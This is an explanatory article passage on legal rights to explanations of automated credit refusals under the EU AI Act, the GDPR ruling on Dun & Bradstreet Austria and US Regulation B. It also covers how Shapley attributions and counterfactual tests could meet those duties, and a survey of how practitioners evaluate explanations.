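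Article 86, as reproduced in *EU AI Act*, lets a person affected by a decision ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. *EU AI Act Article 86*, an unofficial guide for deployers, notes that the right applies even if a human makes the final decision, as the loan officer does.

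The 2026 regulation postponed Article 13 to 2 December 2027 for credit assessment and other stand-alone high-risk uses. The postponement did not name Article 86, so the general date of 2 August 2026 in *Article 113, EU AI Act* still applies to Article 86.

Applicants may have to wait longer to use Article 86. The right depends on the system being high-risk, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed to December 2027. A lender could argue that Article 86 has no effect until then. The European Union also exempted high-risk systems already in use before the new date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A lender that replaces one language model with another could therefore lose the exemption if the replacement counts as a significant change.

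Attribution scores could help satisfy both articles but would not be enough for either. For Article 13, the provider could give the lender scores to help interpret a recommendation, along with the method's value function, baseline and known failures. For Article 86, faithful scores could identify the main elements of a refusal, but they would not describe the system's role, such as how often the loan officer overrules it. A table of decimals is also unlikely to be clear to most applicants.

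### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the leading case, in which a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

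The full judgment, on the legal website BAILII, shows why the customer needed more than the company's own account. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested very good credit, but the assessment the operator used had rated her as not creditworthy. The Austrian court saw clear signs that the company's information did not match the facts.

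The EU court ruled that the company must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

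Shapley values fit this ruling poorly. The impossibility theorem shows that nobody can reliably infer from the score alone, such as 0.317 for debt, how much less debt would have led to approval. A direct test matches the court's suggestion much better. The lender could write: "With debts at 30% of your income instead of 45%, the service recommended approval in nine of ten trials." The lender would have to run that test on the version of the service that made the decision.

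The words "actually applied" also make it risky to rely on the model's own stated reasons or on a surrogate, since either can be plausible but wrong. A lender that sends such an explanation untested could repeat Dun & Bradstreet's mistake.

This right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a lender might argue that its loan officer's involvement exempts the decision. That argument may fail. In the Austrian case, the company that produced the assessment had the duty to explain, even though the phone operator refused the contract.

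### Adverse-action notices in the United States

American lenders must give refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision, or tell them they can ask for the reasons. Under Regulation B, it isn't enough to cite the lender's internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score (quoted in America's Credit Unions, *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*).

*Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, requires the reasons in a notice to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The notice can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason, but giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason.

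This duty is the closest match for an attribution score, because the lender must state which factors mattered rather than what would change the result. One method that the commentary allows for credit scores compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who barely passed. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for debt and 20 for income, while those who barely passed average 30 and 35. The applicant is 20 points below average on debt and 15 below on income, so the notice lists debt first.

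For a score that adds up points, these differences equal the Shapley values with the barely approved applicants as the baseline. A language model doesn't award points to separate fields, so Shapley values are a natural way to extend the accepted method to it. The commentary allows other methods that give substantially similar results, but doesn't address Shapley values for a language model.

The choice of baseline could determine what the notice contains. For example, a lender could keep the postcode out of the notice by picking a reference applicant with the same postcode as the refused one. An auditor should therefore check the notice against direct tests of each field.

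The CFPB had published two circulars about such notices that addressed complex algorithms and AI. It withdrew both in May 2025, along with many other guidance documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). The withdrawal did not repeal the regulation. The official commentary still requires that reasons accurately describe the factors considered, a requirement quoted in one of the withdrawn circulars, CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023). The CFPB also announced that it would reduce its enforcement, although other federal agencies and the states share some of its powers.

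A separate rule change affects a lender's legal risk if an audit finds that postcodes affect decisions. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes a rule in effect since 21 July 2026 that removes the "effects test", under which a neutral policy could be unlawful because of its unequal effects. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, lenders remain liable if they use neutral factors as proxies with discriminatory intent. Counterfactual pairs can show that the postcode changes decisions, but not why the lender left it on the form. Evidence of intent would have to come from elsewhere, such as the lender's emails or its response to earlier audit results.

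### The people who use explanations

Few users of explanation methods seem to use them to meet legal duties. For a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that involved explanations. Only three (8.8%) named regulatory compliance as a goal, while 20 wanted to understand patterns in data.

Feature attribution was the most popular kind of method. The 24 respondents (70.6%) who used it mentioned 16 different techniques. Eighteen chose their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and ten because rigorous research supported it.

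Most worryingly, fifteen respondents (44.1%) didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight (23.5%) either hadn't evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. Fifteen had compared explanations with expert knowledge, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. A lender that worked this way could send thousands of refusal letters with plausible but false reasons.

With only 34 respondents, these percentages are imprecise. Even if the sample were random, the true figure behind the 44.1% could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 61%. Three respondents aimed at compliance, which is too few to tell us much about how regulated lenders work. Twenty-six respondents said the methods had helped moderately or significantly, but Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. They also cite earlier work in which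 practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

Published research offers limited help with this problem. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer questions about 617 papers on explainability from three leading conferences. According to its answers, 77% proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% included a study with users. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them.

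Fifteen of the survey's respondents also had difficulty explaining results to end users. A court-appointed expert may want the full log and every score, while a refused applicant needs a few reasons and enough detail to dispute them. A lender can test its refusal letters by asking volunteers to read them and predict which changes to an application would reverse the decision. It can then resubmit the application with those changes and check the result. Wrong predictions would show that the letter misstates the reasons for the decision or that readers misunderstood it, and the lender would have to correct either problem.
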